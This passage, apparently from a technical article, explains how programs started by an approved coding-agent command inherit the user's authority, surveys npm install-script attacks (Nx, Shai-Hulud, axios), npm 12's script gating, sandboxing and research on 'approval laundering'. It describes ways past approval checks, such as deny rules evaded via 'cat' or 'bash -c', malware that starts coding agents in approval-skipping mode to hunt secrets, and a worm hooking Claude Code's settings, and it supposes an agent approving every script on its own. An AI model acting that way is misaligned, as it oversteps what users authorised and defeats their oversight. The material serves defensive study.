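# What child processes may do after a coding agent's command is approved

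## How a started program gets its powers, and what an approval covers

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools for editing files and running shell commands. Programmers use such agents to fix bugs, add features and run tests, and much of that work consists of starting other programs, such as compilers, test runners and package managers. Because a wrong command can delete files or leak passwords, many agents need approval before they run a command. The approver, which decides whether the command may run, can be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

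The approver judges a line of text, the entry command. The entry command usually starts other programs, which start more. All of these are its descendants. On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, a descendant by default gets nearly all the powers of the program that started it, although nobody approved what it does.

### From a line of text to a running program

A language model produces text and cannot run programs itself. The program around it, called the harness, treats part of that text as a request to use a tool, such as the shell tool with the argument `make test`. The harness checks the request against its rules or shows it to the user. If the rules or the user allow it, the harness starts a shell, which is a program that interprets command lines, and passes it the command. The shell then finds and starts the program specified in the command.

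This check covers the tool call and nothing after it. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, gives examples of what it misses. A rule that bars Claude Code's file-reading tool from the user's SSH keys (the files that log the user in to other machines) has no effect on `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a shell command that prints the same key. A rule against commands beginning with `rm -rf` misses a script that deletes files, and even the same command inside `bash -c`. An allow rule blocks nothing, since it only skips the approval prompt. The slides describe deny patterns as "guardrails against accidents", which seems fair, since they do little against a program that is already running.

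### Fork, exec and what a child receives

Unix starts a program in two steps. First, a running process calls `fork`, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, makes a near-exact copy of it. According to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, parent and child have separate memory with the same content at the start. The call returns the child's process number to the parent and zero to the child, so the code can take a different path in each. Then the child calls `exec` (on Linux, `execve`), which replaces the program inside the process with another. Ubuntu's *execve* calls it "highly misleading" to describe this as executing a new process, because the process keeps its number and most of its attributes.

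Between the two steps the child is still running its parent's code, and this is a convenient moment to give up powers. System services do so routinely: a service with administrator rights forks, switches the child to a less powerful user and only then calls `exec`. Passing on fewer rights than one holds is known as attenuation. Shells and build tools generally leave it out, so the new program starts with the following:

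- The user's identity. Fork copies the parent's user and group numbers, and an ordinary `exec` keeps them. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the kernel uses these numbers to decide which files a process may access and which other processes it may send signals to.
- The environment, a list of named text values. Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes how the child gets a copy of its parent's list. Developers often keep access tokens there, and every descendant then gets the tokens too. Other values affect which code runs. `PATH` lists the directories in which to look for programs, and `CC` can select the compiler that the build tool `make` uses.
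- Open files. The child gets copies of the parent's file descriptors, the numbers through which a process uses its open files, and they survive `exec` unless the parent marked them to close. Since the kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, a child can go on using a file that it could not have opened itself.
- The working directory, which, as Linux man-pages' *chdir(2)* explains, is the starting point for any file name that does not begin with a slash.
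- Existing restrictions. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes a setting that passes to every descendant and that none of them can remove. Filters on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, also persist across `exec`.

Fork leaves many things out of the child process, but almost all of them are bookkeeping, such as timers, pending signals and counts of processor time, so the child can still read its parent's files.

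A descendant can get more power than its parent had if its program file has the set-user-ID bit. `exec` then gives the process the effective identity of the file's owner, who may be the administrator. The no-new-privileges setting makes the kernel ignore that bit. `exec` also accepts a text file whose first line names an interpreter, and that interpreter may itself be a script, up to four levels deep. The name in an approved command can therefore refer to a text file that anyone working on the project can edit.

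### Children that outlive their parents

When a parent process ends, its children keep running, and by default they get no signal that it has ended. The kernel assigns each orphan a new parent, normally init, the first process on the system. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* describes how an ancestor can take over this role for its own descendants. So a test script can start a server in the background and exit. The server keeps running after the harness has reported the command as finished, and its recorded parent is no longer the script.

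To track everything a command started, a harness needs something more durable than the parent's process ID. A child begins in its parent's process group and session, which shells use to manage jobs, but it can leave both with a single call to `setsid`. A Linux control group, or cgroup, is harder to leave. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that a new process starts in its parent's cgroup. The harness can create a cgroup for one command and later read `cgroup.procs` to list its live members. The `populated` field shows whether any process remains in the group or in groups below it. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` ends them all, including any that are forking at that moment.

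Moving a process into a cgroup leaves its existing children where they were, so the harness has to move the shell in before the shell starts anything. A process can also move itself out if it has write access to the right control files, so the harness has to deny it that access. Even then, cgroup membership only makes it easy to count descendants, limit their resource use and kill them. It does not by itself restrict which files they read or which hosts they contact.

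### An example: `make test`

Suppose an agent working on a small C project proposes `make test`, and the user says yes. `make` is an old and common build tool. It reads a file called `Makefile` in the working directory, which lists named targets and the commands for each. In this project the target `test` compiles a test program and runs it:

```
coding agent
└── shell                 make test
    └── make              reads Makefile
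        ├── compiler      turns run_tests.c into run_tests
        └── test program  ./run_tests
```

The real process tree usually has more processes, because `make` often starts an extra shell to run a line of the Makefile and compilers tend to start an assembler and a linker. Without a sandbox, the four main processes compare as follows.

| Process | What its job needs | What it could read, write or contact | What the approver saw |
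|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | To start `make` | Any file open to the user, and any host the machine can reach | The whole line |
| `make` | To read the Makefile and file dates, and start the listed commands | The same | The name `make` and the word `test` |
| Compiler | To read source files and write the finished program | The same | Nothing |
| Test program | To read test data, write temporary files and perhaps contact a local database | The same | Nothing |

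The compiler has no reason to open a network connection, but it could. The test program could read the user's SSH keys, change files in an unrelated project or send a token from its environment to a stranger's server. What it does depends on `run_tests.c`, which the agent may have written a few minutes earlier. In practice, approving `make test` means approving whatever the Makefile and the test code contain when the command runs.

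### Authority and the confused deputy

A process's authority is everything it can cause to happen, through its own rights and through programs that act for it. For example, suppose the only SSH key on the disk is encrypted and the test program doesn't have the passphrase. The test program can still log in to the user's servers if its environment holds the address of an ssh-agent, a background program that uses the unlocked key on the user's behalf.

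Almost all of this is ambient authority, which a process has because of the user it runs as, not because anyone granted it for the task. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the best-known account of what can go wrong. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler the right to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

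Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons for sending output elsewhere. It could not refuse all of SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. Checking only for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not specify, when it opened a file, which one it was serving.

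Hardy also briefly mentions a related problem that is closer to the `make test` case. Anyone who runs a program gives it their authority. A malicious program, usually called a Trojan horse, can misuse that authority without being tricked into it.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, apply the confused deputy problem to coding agents. The agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever outside file or tool description it last retrieved. The comparison is useful but a little loose, because Hardy's compiler held two grants of authority, whereas a web page grants an agent none and only influences how it uses its user's. Requiring the agent to declare whose authority it was using would not help much, because it would always name the user.

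### Least privilege, and some ways to approach it

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), argued that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This principle of least privilege mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. A companion rule, fail-safe defaults, says that a program should start with no access and gain it only where someone has given permission. A program started through fork and exec instead inherits its parent's access by default, and someone has to act to remove it.

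Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object, and they were wary of designs that remember the result of an earlier check. Approving an entry command relies on such a remembered result, because one decision has to cover perhaps thousands of later file and network operations.

Least privilege is harder to define for a build, because the person approving `make test` rarely knows which files the tests will read, and whoever wrote the Makefile may not know either. The build fails if the limits are too tight, but limits that are too loose protect very little. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

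Attempts to narrow what descendants can do mostly draw on a few older techniques:

- A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would have held one for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output, and a user with no capability for the billing file would have had none to give.
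- Taint tracking puts labels on processes, files and connections to record where their data came from and who may read it, and it passes the labels along as the data moves, so that the system can judge a later action by what influenced it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early version in the ADEPT system, which gave output the highest classification level it had met among the inputs.
- A sandbox is a set of limits on files and network access, enforced from outside the program it confines. Claude Code and Codex can both put one around a shell command, and the command's descendants are then inside it too.

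### The question an approval leaves open

When an approver accepts an entry command, which rights should its descendants have?

The question is older than coding agents. A person who types `make test` starts the same process tree with the same rights as an agent would, and few people read the Makefile first. Hegelich and colleagues regard many of the serious failures in coding agents as old operating-system problems that agents accelerate. With an agent, though, text written by strangers can influence which command is chosen, and the agent can propose commands much faster than a person can examine them.

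Most surprises come from legitimate tools that do more than their names suggest. A `test` target might delete an old build directory, download a missing library or upload a test coverage report. Each of these is an effect, meaning a change or contact that the command causes, and the approver could not see it in the command's text. Giving approvers better information would solve much of this problem. Blocking every unexpected effect would break many working builds.

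In the hostile case, someone else wrote the script and meant it to go unnoticed, so the limits must hold against an author who is trying to get around them. An attacker can use an install hook, a script in a package that the package manager runs automatically during installation, or replace a tool that the developer already trusts. Hegelich and colleagues recount the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which affected about $6.34 billion. The attackers tampered with a developer's copy of `pyenv`, a program for switching between versions of Python, and then moved through an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers. An approver who saw `pyenv` in a proposed command on the first developer's machine would have had no reason to refuse it.

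## npm install: code that runs because a package was added

Install hooks are one of the clearest examples of code that runs without anyone's approval. When a coding agent proposes `npm install axios`, the approver sees one package name. The command may download dozens of other packages, and until July 2026 it also ran any install scripts they contained.

### How npm runs install scripts

npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript. Its registry, the public store it downloads from, holds over 3.57 million packages, according to Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* Every package has a file called `package.json`, which lists the other packages it needs (its dependencies) and can define scripts under short names:

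```
"scripts": {
  "test": "node test.js",
  "postinstall": "node setup.js"
}
```

The `test` script runs only when someone asks for it. `postinstall` is one of a few names that npm treats specially. Before version 12, `npm install` worked roughly as follows:

1. npm read the project's `package.json` and worked out the full list of packages to install, including the dependencies of dependencies.
2. It downloaded them and unpacked them into a directory called `node_modules`.
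3. It looked in each package for scripts named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, and ran any it found through a shell.
4. If a package contained a file called `binding.gyp` but no install script, npm ran `node-gyp`, a tool that compiles C and C++ code.

Each of those shells was a child of npm, so it had the user's full authority. Guo and colleagues point out that all this happened before the developer had used any of the package's code.

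Some packages use install scripts to compile C++ code for the user's machine, and testing tools often use them to download a browser. Guo and colleagues cite research from 2022 that found install scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages, but they also cite a 2019 count in which an average package implicitly trusted 79 third-party packages. If scripts were spread evenly, one or two of those 79 would have one. This is only a rough guide, because the real distribution is uneven and both counts are several years old, but it suggests that a developer who never chose a package with an install script could easily have run one.

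### The Nx compromise

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about 6 million installs a week. In *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem, Strumpflohner explains how attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's automated workflows to steal its npm publishing token. On August 26, 2025, they published eight malicious versions of the main package and malicious versions of seven supporting packages.

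These packages had a `postinstall` script that searched the user's computer for sensitive data and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. The script uploaded the data through GitHub's command-line tool, which used the victim's login, so it needed no password, much as in the ssh-agent example. Strumpflohner also advises users to check their shell's start-up files for a new line that shuts the computer down, which would still take effect days after the install command finished.

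By Strumpflohner's account, the malicious versions were available for four hours, but according to a copy of the project's security advisory at Miggo, two of the supporting packages stayed on the registry until the next morning. The fake releases lacked npm's provenance signature, which links a package to the system that built it. The missing signature helped Nx recognize them, but npm installed unsigned packages anyway.

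*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the best account of the damage. The attack publicly leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 distinct secrets that still worked. Attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitHub had removed the first set of leaked files fairly quickly, but more than 24 hours later almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them were still valid.

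The script also looked for the command-line versions of three coding agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found in a mode that skips approval prompts, with a request to list files that might hold secrets. So a developer who had approved one `npm install` could have an agent running unsupervised on the same machine. Approval settings offered limited protection, since a program that starts an agent can usually choose the agent's settings too.

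This part of the attack worked badly. About half of the victims had one of the three tools installed, and Wiz found that the tools extracted data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini is limited by default to its working directory. Many other searches covered only Nx's directory and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz counted fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI tools picked out. Most of the harm came from the ordinary code in the script, which collected environment variables and tokens directly.

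### Shai-Hulud and axios

Less than a month later, a worm known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) dates the worm's disclosure to September 15, 2025, and lists packages from the security company CrowdStrike among those affected. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the worm compromised over 500 packages. The worm searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and published what it found. If the victim could publish npm packages, it logged in as that person, added itself to their packages and released new versions.

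In *Package Manager Sandboxing*, Nesbitt (2026) traces the worm's spread to `postinstall` scripts. The worm also wrote a hook into Claude Code's settings file so it would run again with the agent's privileges after the user cleaned up the downloaded packages.

In 2026 attackers reached axios, a package for making web requests that had 101 million weekly downloads, as Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, noted on the day. Openwall (2026) reproduces part of the maintainer's own post-mortem, which blames a social-engineering campaign that gave the attackers access to the maintainer's computer and npm account. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) identifies two bad versions, released on March 31. Both listed a new dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, and the install script was in that package. With one of those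 versions, an approved command led to the following processes:

```
coding agent
└── shell               npm install axios
    └── npm             downloads axios and plain-crypto-js
        └── shell       postinstall script of plain-crypto-js
            └── program that gives a stranger control of the machine
```

Reading the scripts in axios would not have revealed the problem. Datadog Security Labs found that the script in `plain-crypto-js` removed all traces of the hook from the disk after it ran, so reading that package afterwards would not have helped either. npm withdrew the compromised versions within about three hours.

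### What npm 12 blocks

The obvious remedy is to block these scripts unless someone allows them. npm had long offered an option to ignore scripts, but it was off by default. pnpm, another package manager that uses the same registry, began blocking them by default in version 10. According to Robert, a blogger who looked up the release dates in the registry, that version came out on January 7, 2025, eighteen months before npm 12.0.0 made the same change on July 8, 2026.

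GitHub, which owns npm, listed the changes in advance (GitHub, 2026), and its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms that they are now the defaults. The table shows what runs in npm 12 with its default settings.

| Code | Does it run without further permission? |
|---|---|
| A dependency's `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts | No |
| The automatic `node-gyp` build of a dependency with a `binding.gyp` file | No |
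| The `prepare` script of a dependency that comes from Git, a local file or a link | No |
| The project's own install scripts | Yes |
| A script that someone starts with `npm run` | Yes |
| A package's ordinary code, once a program imports it | Yes |

npm 12 also refuses by default to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or from web addresses outside the registry, even when another package asks for them. GitHub's reason for the Git rule is that such a dependency could bring a settings file that replaced the Git program, and so run code even for users who had told npm to ignore scripts. Local files and directories keep their old defaults.

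The `node-gyp` rule matters because a package can run code through the automatic build without declaring an install script. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, describes a series of attacks that did this and got past scanners that checked only declared scripts. Gooding writes for Socket, a company that sells protection against such packages, and reports that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time.

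### How a package gets approved

When npm 12 meets a script that nobody has allowed, it skips the script, finishes the installation and prints a list of what it skipped. The user can then run `npm approve-scripts` with the names of the packages to allow. The command records the decision in the project's `package.json`, where the rest of the team gets it too:

```
"allowScripts": {
  "sharp@0.34.5": true,
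  "canvas": true,
  "some-package": false
}
```

This example allows one version of `sharp`, every version of `canvas` and no version of `some-package`. According to npm's documentation, an approval covers a single version by default, and users have to ask if they want to approve every version. A denial always covers every version and overrides any later attempt to approve the package. The one exception to the default is when the project's record of installed packages is too old to show where a package came from. npm can't verify the version in that case, so it approves the package by name alone and prints a warning.

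Under npm 12's rules, a project that had approved Nx by name would have run the malicious script as soon as it installed the new release, while one that had approved only an earlier version would have skipped it. But approval by version makes routine updates tedious, since each new version needs approval again. ApostropheCMS, which makes a content management system, calls this default "a trap for a long-lived project" and finds approval by name "usually the practical choice" for packages that a team intends to keep updating. That may well be true for many teams, but approval by name gives up much of the protection against a trusted package that becomes malicious.

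A version number identifies only the package that npm downloaded. An approved script can download another file when it runs, and that file may change from day to day even if the version number stays the same.

The default has other drawbacks. According to Gooding, a package with uncompiled C++ code installs without an error and fails later, when a program tries to load it. `sharp`, `bcrypt` and `better-sqlite3` are among the packages that need approval for this reason, and tools such as Playwright and Electron need approval to download their large program files. A stricter setting makes npm stop with an error at the first unapproved script, which is easier to diagnose on an automated build server.

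npm lists the packages waiting for approval and the command each would run, but a command such as `node setup.js` doesn't show what `setup.js` does. Gooding mentions a proposal for a review report that would show whether a script contacts the network, reads environment variables or writes outside its own directory, and whether it has changed since the last approved version.

Latch, a research system that Elizabeth Wyss and colleagues presented in 2022, took a similar approach. It produced a manifest summarizing what a package did during installation and compared it with a policy written by the user. With such a policy, users can accept or reject a script based on its effects, whereas npm's list only lets them allow or block a package.

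Automatic scanners could help an approver too. Guo and colleagues tested 11 of them on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. The best, IntelGuard, compares a package with reports of known malware. It scored 95.98% on F1, a measure lowered by both missed malware and false alarms. Some other scanners missed more than half of the malware. Detection is difficult because the same function call can start a build script or give an attacker a remote shell, and the code alone often doesn't show which.

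A further weakness is that a coding agent can approve scripts on its own unless the harness reserves that decision for someone else. npm keeps its approvals in `package.json`, which agents edit all the time, and `npm approve-scripts` is an ordinary shell command with an option that approves everything at once. An agent that finds a module missing after an install might run that command as a sensible repair.

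Even when a user approves a script carefully, the script and every program it starts have the user's full authority. npm 12 moves the approval one step down the process tree, from the install command to each package's script, but it doesn't reduce what an approved script can do.

### What still runs

Robert stresses that npm 12 doesn't change how a project's own scripts run. The project's `postinstall` script still runs after every `npm install`, and an agent that has just edited `package.json` may have written that script. `npm run build` also still runs whatever the project defines as its `build` script.

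A package can do harm without an install script. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of downloads that kept its malicious loader in its ordinary code and used no install hook. Such code runs when a program imports the package. With a coding agent, that may happen within seconds of installation, because agents often install a package and then run the tests.

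The new default still helps, because a typical project installs many packages that it never imports on a given machine. It also gives people some time to notice a bad release, but it does not stop attackers from publishing one. The ChainDrop worm appeared on August 4, 2026, less than a month after npm 12. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that it compromised more than 430 packages, and that the malicious versions had valid provenance signatures because the attackers had released them through the projects' real publishing systems. Muncaster does not specify whether the worm ran during installation or on import, so the case is not evidence for or against npm 12's script blocking.

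Some package managers add a waiting period for new releases. Since April 2026, pnpm has by default refused any version less than 24 hours old, which would have blocked the bad axios releases. npm has a similar setting, but it is off by default. Robert points out that the wait also delays security fixes by a day.

### Confining the script or replacing it

Nesbitt sorts the possible responses to install-time code into three groups. A package manager can gate the code by controlling whether it runs, as npm 12 does. It can confine the code in a sandbox. Or it can replace the code with data describing what needs to be done, which the package manager carries out itself.

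Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on macOS, now does all three to some degree. Nesbitt, who helps maintain it, reports that it has sandboxed builds on macOS since 2015. Version 6.0.0, from June 2026, added a sandbox on Linux and began requiring explicit trust before running code from third-party package collections, which Homebrew calls taps. According to Homebrew (2026), developers now see a summary of dependencies and a confirmation prompt by default before an install changes anything.

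Version 7.0.0 followed on September 13, 2026. It begins to split installation into two phases:

- The fetch phase has network access and can write to Homebrew's download caches.
- The install phase runs offline and can only read those caches.

This works because a build usually needs the network only to obtain its materials. Homebrew's *Formula Cookbook* shows the same order for building a package by hand, first at a prompt with network access and then at an offline one. Sandboxed builds also can't read the user's home directory by default, so a malicious build script would have trouble finding secrets or sending them anywhere.

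Homebrew is also replacing some install-time code with lists of declared steps. Package definitions can currently include arbitrary Ruby code that runs after installation. Under the new system, Homebrew receives the steps as signed data and carries them out itself. Each step can do only what Homebrew supports, so a reviewer can read the list and know what will happen. But package authors have to rewrite their code and may find that no step does what they need. Homebrew plans to remove support for the old Ruby code in December 2027.

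In the 7.0.0 release notes, which Nesbitt quotes, the maintainers describe tap trust as the main protection against malicious third-party applications and warn that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run". Vendors' `.pkg` installers still run outside the sandbox, and installed applications run with the user's privileges. The release also fixed a sandbox escape in which confined code could get LaunchServices, the part of macOS that opens applications, to act for it outside the sandbox.

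Homebrew's *Software Supply Chain Security* emphasizes people more than the sandbox. A maintainer reviews every change to the official package definitions, and Homebrew's own servers build most of the packages, so most users never run a build script. The document still describes supply-chain security as "not a solved problem".

opam, the package manager for the OCaml language, has confined builds for longer. Nesbitt dates its default sandbox to version 2.0 in 2018. opam downloads packages outside the sandbox and then runs their build and install commands inside it, without network access. On Linux, those commands can write only to the build directory. On Windows opam has no sandbox, and its maintainers are looking for a replacement for the current tool on Linux because it causes trouble inside containers.

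Nix, which builds packages from exact descriptions of their inputs, has isolated builds on Linux by default since 2019. Its sandbox "is not primarily intended as a security mechanism", according to a 2024 security advisory, again quoted by Nesbitt. The maintainers mainly want a build to give the same result on every machine, which it might not if it could read undeclared files or fetch things from the network. These limits also hinder attackers, but a sandbox designed for repeatable builds may leave gaps that a security tool would have to close.

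A sandbox can also be missing without the user noticing. The Swift language's package manager runs code in a sandbox on macOS, but runs the same command without one on Linux. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults, it would refuse to run the command on Linux, which would break every Linux build.

The three approaches would each have affected the axios attack differently. A gate stops the script unless someone has approved `plain-crypto-js`, which they might do by approving every package at once. An offline sandbox lets the script start but prevents it from downloading the remote-control program. If packages could only list declared steps, the attackers could not have used a script, but the attack could still have worked if one of those steps could download and run a program.

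None of these three approaches checks what an installation produces, and Nesbitt says that job remains to be done. A build without network access can still put malicious code into the program it produces, which the user then runs outside the sandbox. npm 12 has much the same gap when a program imports a package.

Some package managers have avoided install-time code from the start. Robert notes that Go runs nothing when it fetches a module and that PHP's Composer runs only the main project's scripts, but attributes this to design rather than greater virtue. Parts of the npm ecosystem are moving in the same direction. Gooding cites the package `esbuild`, which publishes a ready-made program for each type of computer and lets npm pick the right one, so no script has to compile or download anything. pnpm's lead maintainer has proposed sandboxing approved scripts with the same operating-system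 tools that coding agents use (Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock).

### Checks in the agent's tool loop

These measures all take effect once the package manager is running. A harness can also check what an agent is about to install before the command starts. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a tool that does this in Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent. The tool runs whenever the agent tries to edit a file that lists dependencies or run a package manager command.

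YUL checks for outdated versions and for packages that don't exist. Agents often recall outdated versions from their training data, and these may have known security flaws. Language models also sometimes invent plausible package names, which an attacker can register and use to publish malware. In either case YUL blocks the edit or command and returns a message with the reason, and the agent tries again. For `numpy==1.26.4`, for example, the message would give the latest version number.

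Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted each task three times with YUL and three times without, for 720 runs in all. The results below leave out runs in which the agent didn't add the expected dependency.

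| Agent | Outdated version without YUL | Outdated choices that YUL corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 39 of 42 (93%) |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 of 139 runs (39%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The overall figures combine package systems with very different results. Both agents chose an outdated version in every run that involved GitHub Actions, which has no command for looking up the latest one. With npm, neither agent chose an outdated version in any valid run without YUL (nine runs for Claude Code and eight for OpenCode), so there was nothing to correct. `npm install` picks the newest release when the command doesn't specify one.

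YUL shows that a check in the tool loop can reliably change an agent's choice, and more firmly than an instruction in a prompt. But the check always enforces the latest release. For about three hours on March 31, 2026, the newest axios was malware, and YUL's rule would have accepted it and steered agents away from older, safe versions. Sharma and colleagues count waiting periods among the causes of outdated dependencies, while pnpm's maintainers treat them as a protection. Both views are reasonable, because old versions have known flaws and very new ones may have undiscovered flaws. A combined rule could require the newest version that is at least a day old, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

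YUL also checks only the commands that the agent itself proposes. It checks the text of `npm install react@19.3.1` before the shell starts, but if the agent runs `make test` and the Makefile contains that same line, a descendant process runs the install, and the tool loop has no separate call to check.

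## The approval-record study: the same build command with two different outcomes

According to npm's documentation, `npm run build` runs whatever the project's `package.json` lists under `build`, so you can tell almost nothing about what the command does from its text.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, built two workspaces to isolate the problem. The agent's command and `package.json` are the same in both, and only `build.js`, the file the command runs, is different. In the first workspace `build.js` writes a file, and in the second it then also makes a network request. The request goes to a loopback address, which is on the same computer, so the experiment contacted no outside server.

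The researchers also fixed a policy in advance: a build may start processes and write files, but it may not use the network. An approver should therefore allow the first build and refuse the second. They compared four ways of deciding:

| Basis for the decision | Script that only writes a file | Script that also uses the network |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the command, as modelled by the researchers | Allow | Allow |
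| General knowledge of what `npm run` does | Allow | Allow |
| A rule to ask again when project files start further code | Ask | Ask |
| The predicted effects, based on the project files | Allow | Deny |

Only the last method gets both builds right. Zhang and colleagues then ran both scripts and observed a network request only from the second. They also built a gate that used the last method, and it kept the second build from starting.

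The first row is weaker evidence than the rest of the table suggests, because it comes from a model of how command approval works. The researchers did not test the two builds with a real product's approval dialog.

### What an approval record contains

An approval record contains an approver's decision and the information on which the approver based it. A harness may later use the record to skip a prompt, and an auditor may use it to find out what the approver agreed to.

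Claude Code's saved rules are a simple example. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user asked to approve `npm test` can choose not to be asked again. Claude Code then saves a rule for `npm test *` (the asterisk stands for any text) in a settings file and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Since the rule matches the text of the command, it still applies after someone has rewritten the tests.

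An approval record can name the approved command exactly and still omit an effect of the programs that the command starts. Zhang and colleagues call this omission approval laundering, but they do not claim that such records are false. Most of the omissions come from build tools working as their makers intended, although the term suggests wrongdoing.

An attacker can also exploit the omission by adding a network request to `build.js` before the approval, perhaps through a contribution to the project or a compromised dependency. A command that the approver has accepted many times will then make that request when it runs.

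### The coverage condition

Zhang and colleagues define a complete record by starting from everything the approved command might do. The execution closure of a command is the set of all runs it can lead to, given the exact command, the project files, the tool versions and the initial state of the workspace. If a script chooses between two actions at random, the closure includes both. It also includes what descendant processes do and what happens before a build fails. A run ends when its processes finish or fall idle, or when one of them makes a request that needs its own approval.

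An approval is closure-bound if its record lists every kind of effect that occurs in any of those runs. In symbols, let *p* be the record, *t* a run and *C* the execution closure. Eff(*t*) is the set of kinds of effect that occur in the run, and Rep(*p*) is the set that the record lists. The condition is:

```
Eff(t) ⊆ Rep(p)   for every run t in C
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

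In the `npm run build` pair, a record based on the command alone lists only {process}. The first build has the effects {process, file} and the second has {process, file, network}, so both break the condition, although the policy forbids only the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a coverage gap, where the record lacks an effect that occurred, from an authorization failure, where the missing effect would have changed the decision. The file write in the first build is only a coverage gap because the policy allows that build.

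A record that listed every kind of effect for every command would always satisfy the condition, but it would be useless to an approver. Any fair test of a record therefore has to count both the listed effects that never happen and the effects that happen but aren't listed.

A single run with an unlisted effect disproves the condition for a command, but clean runs can't prove it, because the next run may behave differently. Proving it would require analysing the code itself. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a suitable technique, abstract interpretation, which works through a script using summaries in place of real values. For instance, it replaces a file name with a pattern that covers every name the script could produce. The analysis produces a list of every effect the script can have, possibly along with some it can't, and the analyser checks this list against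 the script's declared permissions. For a build that downloads code and runs it, the list would probably have to include nearly every effect.

### Why no rule gets both builds right

In Lemma 1, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on policies that decide from the record alone. If two cases have identical records but require different decisions, no such policy can be guaranteed to decide both correctly.

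A rule without any randomness always produces the same answer for the same input, so it either allows both builds or refuses both.

A random rule also can't be right about both builds every time. It allows a build with probability *a* and denies it with probability *d*, and these probabilities are the same for both builds because the input is the same. Always allowing the harmless build requires *a* = 1, and always denying the network build requires *d* = 1. But the rule can't both allow and deny the same build, so *a* + *d* is at most 1. For example, a rule that denies 70% of the time is right about the network build 70% of the time and about the harmless one at most 30% of the time.

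The paper's proof applies the same argument to any two decisions. If μ is the rule's probability distribution over decisions, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two right decisions, then μ({*q*₁}) + μ({*q*₂}) ≤ 1, so the two probabilities can't both equal 1.

The lemma applies only when everything that can affect the policy's decision is the same for both commands, not just their text. A policy that can read `build.js` receives two different inputs, so the lemma doesn't apply to it, though the policy may still misinterpret the script. The lemma also doesn't apply if one decision is right for both builds, as it would be if builds are allowed to use the network.

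If the approver can't get the information that separates the two cases, Zhang and colleagues see four options. The approver can assume the command has all the effects of both builds, ask again, refuse, or contain the effects while the command runs. Refusing is safe but also stops the harmless build.

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found much the same limit in experiments with Claude Code. Wang uses the term for a wider set of six failures in which a harness runs something other than what the person approved. In one scenario, the approved command was `git commit -m "wip"`, but a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically at certain points) added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the approval did not cover. Wang had planted the hook, so this rate does not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

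Wang then tested a token that tied each approval to seven details, including the agent, the session, the tool and the arguments. The token stopped a subagent from using the main agent's approval, because the subagent's identity didn't match. In the commit scenario, it would have changed the outcome of only one run in 20. In nearly all the others, every detail matched the approval, and the difference arose in a process that the approved command started.

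### Six kinds of effect

To measure coverage, Zhang and colleagues sort effects into six classes:

- Process: the command starts a program.
- File: it creates, changes or deletes a file.
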